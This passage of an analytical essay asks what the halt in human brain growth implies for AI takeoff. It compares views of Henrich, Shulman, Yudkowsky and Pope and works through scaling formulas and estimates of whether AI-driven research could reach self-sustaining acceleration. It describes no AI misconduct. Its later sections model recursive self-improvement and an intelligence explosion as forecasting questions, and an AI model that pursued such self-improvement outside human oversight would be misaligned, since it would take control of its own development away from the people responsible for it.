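Competition between groups can exaggerate small differences in the same way. Henrich describes how the Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with dog sleds, boats and bows, and replaced the Dorset, who had no bows. He thinks the Dorset probably once had better technology but lost some of it after their communities spread out and stopped meeting. The Dorset left almost no descendants and the Inuit a great many, a much larger difference than the one between their tools.

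Some modern income comes from contests too. If higher test scores win one applicant a place at medical school, another applicant loses it. The private return can therefore be larger than the social return, which is the opposite of the inventor's case. A figure such as 1 percent of income per IQ point combines both effects without showing which is stronger.

### Explorers who starved where foragers thrived

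Henrich goes further and argues that individual intelligence explains little of human success. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. One expedition to Australia took camels, which escaped and survived because they could smell water from a mile away and digest plants that would poison a person. Humans have lost many such abilities and depend on what others teach them.

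Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows why reasoning alone may fail. Rinsing the root makes it taste better but leaves enough cyanide to harm a person slowly. South American peoples developed a long process that removes the rest. When the plant reached Africa without the process, people ate badly prepared cassava and developed goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. Someone who tastes the rinsed root has no reason to suspect that it will make them ill years later. A modern chemist could find the cyanide in an afternoon, but only with instruments and theories that took centuries to develop.

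The explorers' experience is good evidence that ordinary human intelligence cannot quickly replace accumulated knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about the value of greater intelligence, because the explorers and foragers differed in what they knew, and nobody claims that the explorers were less intelligent. To measure that value, researchers would have to compare more and less intelligent foragers who had the same teachers.

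Shulman also gives culture a large role, but he thinks it made intelligence more valuable, because language and teaching gave a larger brain more to learn. Suppose a larger brain lets someone learn 60 percent of what her group knows instead of 50 percent. That improvement is worth ten times as much in a group that knows 100 useful things as in one that knows 10, because she learns ten more things instead of one.

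Culture could also reduce the need for a large brain. Henrich suggests that once a society knows more than anyone can learn, people specialise and trade, so each person needs to know only part of it. That might explain why brains became smaller after the ice age, if they did. Culture could still have raised the value of a larger brain earlier, when one person could learn most skills.

Knowledge can also disappear. Shulman tells Patel that technology seems to have advanced faster in larger connected populations, and that the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques. If each person who knows a skill has a 10 percent chance of dying before teaching it to anyone, the skill has a 10 percent chance of disappearing when one person knows it and a 0.1 percent chance when three do. An isolated group may therefore lose techniques even if its members are as intelligent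 as anyone else.

Patel argues against Henrich that no amount of cultural evolution would lead chimpanzees to the scientific method. Henrich agrees that genes and culture had to evolve together. He also accepts that raising a society's average IQ might lead to more abstract thinking and better science. His position is therefore compatible with a high social return on intelligence. It mainly counts against the idea that one brilliant individual could achieve much without other people's knowledge.

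### Whether accumulated knowledge was a one-time gain

If humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly because they began to accumulate knowledge, more intelligence might not bring another gain of that size. Yudkowsky examines this objection at length. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but they are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. The more of the achievement we attribute to numbers and communication, the less we can attribute to the power of a single brain.

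He replies first that the causes worked together. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, so communication alone would not have been enough.

His second reply is that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge. Speech is slow, and nobody can copy a complete skill into another person's head. He then answers himself that the first small improvement in sharing might matter most. A simple formula shows what he means. Let N be the number of people and c the share of each person's thinking that others can build on. The thinking available for a single problem is then

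1 + c × (N − 1)

| People | Share passed on | Thinking available |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99 million |

A thousand people who share 1 percent of their thinking do better than 100 million who share none. If the 100 million share even 1 percent, they do far better than the thousand would by sharing everything. In a population of 100 million, raising the amount shared from 0 to 1 percent multiplies the total by a million, while raising it from 1 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 99.

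The first step is therefore proportionally larger, as the objection requires. But the second adds 98 times as much thinking in absolute terms, and a 99-fold increase would still transform a civilisation. So later gains can be large even if the first cannot be repeated. Yudkowsky also points to the printing press, which seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing although it came much later.

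He considers a second possible threshold, at which any mind as general as ours can understand everything that is understandable. The novelist Greg Egan imagines this in *Schild's Ladder*. Yudkowsky finds it less convincing, because some people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Someone with unlimited time and paper could calculate every step of von Neumann's thinking by hand and still not understand the mathematics.

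Overall, he argues that humans may well have crossed important thresholds, but that a species as young as ours has probably not crossed all of them. This is a good reason not to assume that the gains stop at the human level, though it provides no estimate of the next gain. He also admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

### Returns among the most able

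The closest direct evidence comes from people far above the average. Shulman says that income depends more on ability at the top of the range and in science and engineering, as one would expect from the example of many-step problems. The psychologist Camilla Benbow and her colleagues followed children with exceptionally high test scores into adulthood and found that, even within this group, those with higher scores obtained more doctorates and patents. Greater intelligence therefore seems to remain useful beyond a moderately high level.

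It is harder to say whether each additional IQ point is more or less valuable than the last. Psychologists set the scale so that scores follow a bell curve, so a score shows how rare a performance is. The step from 145 to 160 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 100 to 115, which makes it unclear what a rising or falling return per point would mean.

The way researchers find their subjects can also distort the results. Children with very high scores often get special classes and places at better universities, so part of their later success may come from these opportunities rather than their ability. Studies that start with successful scientists make the opposite error. If people can enter the profession through either great ability or great persistence, the less able scientists will tend to be more persistent, and ability will seem to matter less than it does.

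Henrich tells Patel that the most creative people are not those with the highest IQs. That could be true even if high ability helped a great deal. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people have an IQ above 145 and 136,000 have one between 115 and 130. Suppose one in 100 of the first group makes an important invention, and one in 2,000 of the second. The first group then produces about 14 inventors and the second 68, even though each member of the first group is 20 times as likely to become one.

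Opportunity also affects who invents what. Henrich reports that people whose same-sex parent holds a patent in a narrow field, such as synthetic adhesives, are nine times as likely as others to patent in it. He thinks genes are unlikely to explain such a specific choice.

He makes a similar point about Einstein, who examined patents for devices that synchronised clocks along railway lines, and who read about the relativity of time with a small group of friends. Henri Poincaré arrived at the same equations at about the same time but interpreted them less radically. Suppose a discovery is worth 100 units a year for 50 years. The discoverer contributed 5,000 units if nobody else would ever have made it, but only 500 if a rival would have made it five years later. The discoverer may get all the credit in either case, so fame and prizes can exaggerate how much the most able people add.

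Patel replies that the right surroundings do not easily explain why Einstein made several major discoveries in 1905. Henrich accepts that Einstein was exceptional, but notes that he later spent decades resisting quantum mechanics. Patel's point is strong, because luck explains one discovery much better than it explains a series in different fields. Von Neumann's record is also evidence that ability can make a large difference at the top, even among people with access to the same books and colleagues.

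## What the human case can and cannot say about AI takeoff

A forecast of rapid takeoff depends on the claims that machines can exceed human ability by a wide margin and that each improvement will help produce the next quickly enough for progress to speed up. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, chess programs beat every human player, but being good at chess does not help a program write a better chess program.

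The halt in human brain growth bears mainly on the first claim. How much it matters even there depends on why growth stopped.

### What each explanation implies for machines

The table assumes in each row that the explanation is true.

| Why human intelligence stopped rising | Does the cause apply to machines? | What follows about ability above the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on the body | No, though machines have other limits | The halt gives no estimate of the gains |
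| Rising cost of a larger brain | Only if computing also costs more per unit at larger scale | The gains may be large or small |
| Flattening fitness return on cognition | No | Greater ability is possible, but brought few extra descendants |
| Flattening cognitive return on brain tissue | Only to designs that work like a brain | Enlarging such a mind adds less and less ability |
| Harmful mutations | No, because computers can copy software exactly | Human brains could work better without a new design |
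| Civilisation began while intelligence was still rising | It is not a limit | The ceiling is above us, at an unknown height |

Several of these explanations could be true together. Only diminishing cognitive returns would be directly relevant to scaling, because only they imply that a much larger mind would not have been much cleverer. If long wiring was what limited human intelligence, machines would have the same problem only at a much larger size.

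Diminishing fitness returns to intelligence are easier to misread. If foragers gained little from more intelligence because they could already outwit their prey, we can't infer from this how useful more intelligence would be in chip design. The diminishing returns would matter for machines only if they arose because the world contains few problems that greater intelligence can solve.

Animals and AI developers face different constraints, and the difference is clearest for learning. In his interview with Patel, Shulman said that the risk of death compounds over a long childhood, while the cost of adding computer chips rises almost linearly. In his earlier example, a small animal such as a mouse that learns for ten times as long hardly ever survives to reproduce, whereas a developer who uses ten times as many chips pays roughly ten times as much.

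Shulman concludes that animals receive far too little training for the size of their brains. He relies on Chinchilla, a study by the AI company DeepMind on how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data. He says that under its rule, a human-sized brain should get many millions of years of education. The comparison is loose because the rule comes from artificial networks, and Shulman himself says that brains learn more efficiently.

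The contrast is also weaker for people than for mice. If 1 percent of people die each year, 83 percent survive an extra 18 years of childhood, so the lost years of reproduction are a greater disadvantage than the deaths. Mortality is therefore a better explanation for why mice did not become very intelligent than for why human intelligence stopped rising.

### Diminishing returns in machines

Forecasters no longer have to guess from brains how machine ability changes with size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model:

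added points = 6.5 × ln(new compute / old compute)

Doubling the compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, whatever the starting level. Returns per unit of compute still diminish, since going from 1 unit to 2 adds about 4.5 points but going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.065.

Progress continued because developers increased compute so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute alone would add 9 to 10 points a year. Hominin brains took about three million years to triple in size, so the same diminishing returns could have affected our ancestors very differently.

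The relationship has stayed close to this formula over many orders of magnitude of compute, so machines show no obvious sign of a sharp bend near the human level. But information about compute has been scarce since 2024, and shortages of power or money could slow the growth of compute. An index point, like an IQ point, also has no fixed practical value.

One participant in an online discussion expected returns on investment in intelligence to diminish steeply near the human level, and was baffled that many people expect otherwise. The participant gave predictive accuracy as an example. If each improvement halves the errors, accuracy rises from 50 percent to 75, 87.5 and then 93.75 percent, so each improvement adds half as much accuracy as the last.

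A reply pointed out that accuracy matters most in a long chain of reasoning, as in the earlier example of many-step problems. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express this as a formula. If every step is correct with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete half the time without a mistake is

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The formula gives these results for the participant's own figures.

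| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 1 |
| 75% | 25 points | 2.4 |
| 87.5% | 12.5 points | 5.2 |
| 93.75% | 6.25 points | 10.7 |

The gain in accuracy halves each time, while task length roughly doubles. The same progress can therefore look like diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the measure.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on language models, AI systems trained on text. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew, although the test compared at most four sizes of the same kind of model.

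Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy was too optimistic for them. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The results are good evidence that larger models can carry out longer tasks, but adding numbers doesn't require the new ideas that AI research does.

The participant also argued that human dominance depends so much on intelligence that natural selection should have raised it until returns diminished. Another reply was that intelligence, like the forager's trap, may benefit the group more than the individual, so selection could stop raising it even when more would still help the society.

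### When a mind improves itself

Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to support the second claim. He argues that selection pressure on hominin brains was roughly steady, and that ability rose in proportion to the total pressure or somewhat faster. In a self-improving machine, the machine's own work on itself would replace that steady pressure, and would grow with its ability. He calls this step "folding in" the curve.

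A simple version assumes that the rate of effort equals the machine's current ability.

| Ability rises with | Under steady natural selection | In a self-improving machine |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of total effort | Progress slows | Progress is steady |
| Total effort | Progress is steady | Growth is exponential |
| The square of total effort | Progress speeds up | Ability becomes infinite in finite time |

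If hominin progress was steady, as Yudkowsky thinks, evolution would belong in the middle row. But selection on intelligence probably intensified, so the true relationship could be closer to the one in the top row. The fossils also provide no evidence about the shape of that relationship above the human level. A real machine would need experiments and chips as well as ability, which could slow its progress in every row.

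He also argues that engineers should find each step towards intelligence easier than natural selection did, because they can plan a whole design. He would therefore be astonished if they took 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match *Homo sapiens*. This inference is reasonable if AI development follows the same path as evolution. But machines can excel at one task and be poor at another, so they may never resemble *Homo erectus*.

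Shulman's case for takeoff depends much less on human evolution. He points to a period in which computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the research workforce grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If computers could do the researchers' work, each doubling of computing power per dollar would roughly double the labour available, several times the increase needed for the next doubling. He says that each doubling of the workforce has probably yielded fewer doublings of computing power per dollar since then, and that any other scarce input would slow the process.

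### Pope's objection to the evolutionary analogy

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment in training when an AI's abilities suddenly become much greater and more general, as human abilities did when culture began to accumulate.

Pope explains the human case by culture, which lets people pass on some of what they learn. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. On his figures, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genes. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

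The sudden human advance therefore came from ending an enormous waste of learning. Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their effort into training large models and don't delete billions of learners after each small design change. So AI could not make a comparable sudden gain by ending such waste.

He doubted that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design and training as it did for the final training run. He may have underestimated the tuning, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Those figures cover a later year and more than one model. But even if developers could reuse all the compute that went to experiments, they would gain a factor of about ten, far less than a billion.

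Pope argues persuasively that the sudden human jump is no reason to expect another if we know what caused it and developers have removed that cause. By the same reasoning, if the birth canal stopped human brain growth, the halt is no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

Pope's advice not to refer to evolution at all when forecasting the rate of AI development is too strong if it extends to how far ability can rise. Brains are physical systems with general intelligence, and Pope thinks that larger or more efficient brains made our ancestors steadily more capable. He also accepts that takeoff could be fast if AIs do AI research or seek out training data that improves them, though he expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

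### Measuring the feedback loop

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI improvement feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

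The return to research is how much algorithms improve, in proportional terms, when research effort increases. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which gives 6.5 for the last quantity. The research gain per point then has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on productivity was uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive.

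The difference matters because the gains compound. The next table starts with a discovery that makes algorithms 10 percent more efficient and shows the further improvements that result from better AI alone.

| Research gain per index point | Initial improvement | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 12% | 14% |

In the top row, the effect fades, although overall progress can continue while companies add people and chips. This is a measurable version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and none of its quantities depends on why hominin brains stopped growing.

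The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the increase per point was only about 4 percent. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. A return of 1.9 would lower the threshold to about 8 percent, just below the increase per point implied by a fourfold gain.

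Two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The gain per point also seems to be increasing as models improve. The fact that AI has not yet reached the threshold is therefore weak evidence that it will not do so soon.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but think they are probably approaching it. They estimate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress.

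Other things might well slow an AI takeoff. Experiments need chips, training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that part needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when the part it hasn't improved becomes the main obstacle.

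Company figures on automation do not measure this effect. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, but code is only one input to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public effort to train a small language model faster, in which 82 improvements produced a 33-fold speedup, with only small contributions from AI agents.

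### How the measurements change the argument

The evidence that machines can outperform people on particular tasks is stronger than the evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat human experts who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program or process perform better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons of decisions about what to do next in AI research. Models still did poorly on complex debugging.

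AI progress is easier where a computer can check the answer. Chan and colleagues explain that in mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Biology often requires feedback from the real world, which is slower and more expensive to get. AI could therefore become superhuman in mathematics long before it does in most other fields, and rapid progress in a few fields need not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere.

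Such results make the halt less important as evidence about whether machines can exceed human ability. The next table returns to the forecaster who first thought gains were 50 percent likely to flatten near the human level and then learned of the halt. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if gains stay high as if they flatten.

| Evidence considered | Probability of flattening, loose limits | Probability of flattening, severe limits |
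|---|---|---|
| The halt only | 91% | 53% |
| The halt and one such result | 50% | 10% |
| The halt and two independent results | 9% | 1% |

After two test results, the dispute about the birth canal matters much less. But real test results are rarely independent, because many come from similar training methods, and success at optimisation may be only weak evidence about scientific judgement. The halt in human intelligence growth therefore remains stronger evidence in fields where ability is hard to test.

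The halt in human intelligence is weak evidence about the speed of AI takeoff. Even conclusive evidence that human intelligence stopped increasing only because of the birth canal would not change the estimated 9 percent gain in research productivity or the 15 percent threshold. Better data on how AI companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers could change both figures.
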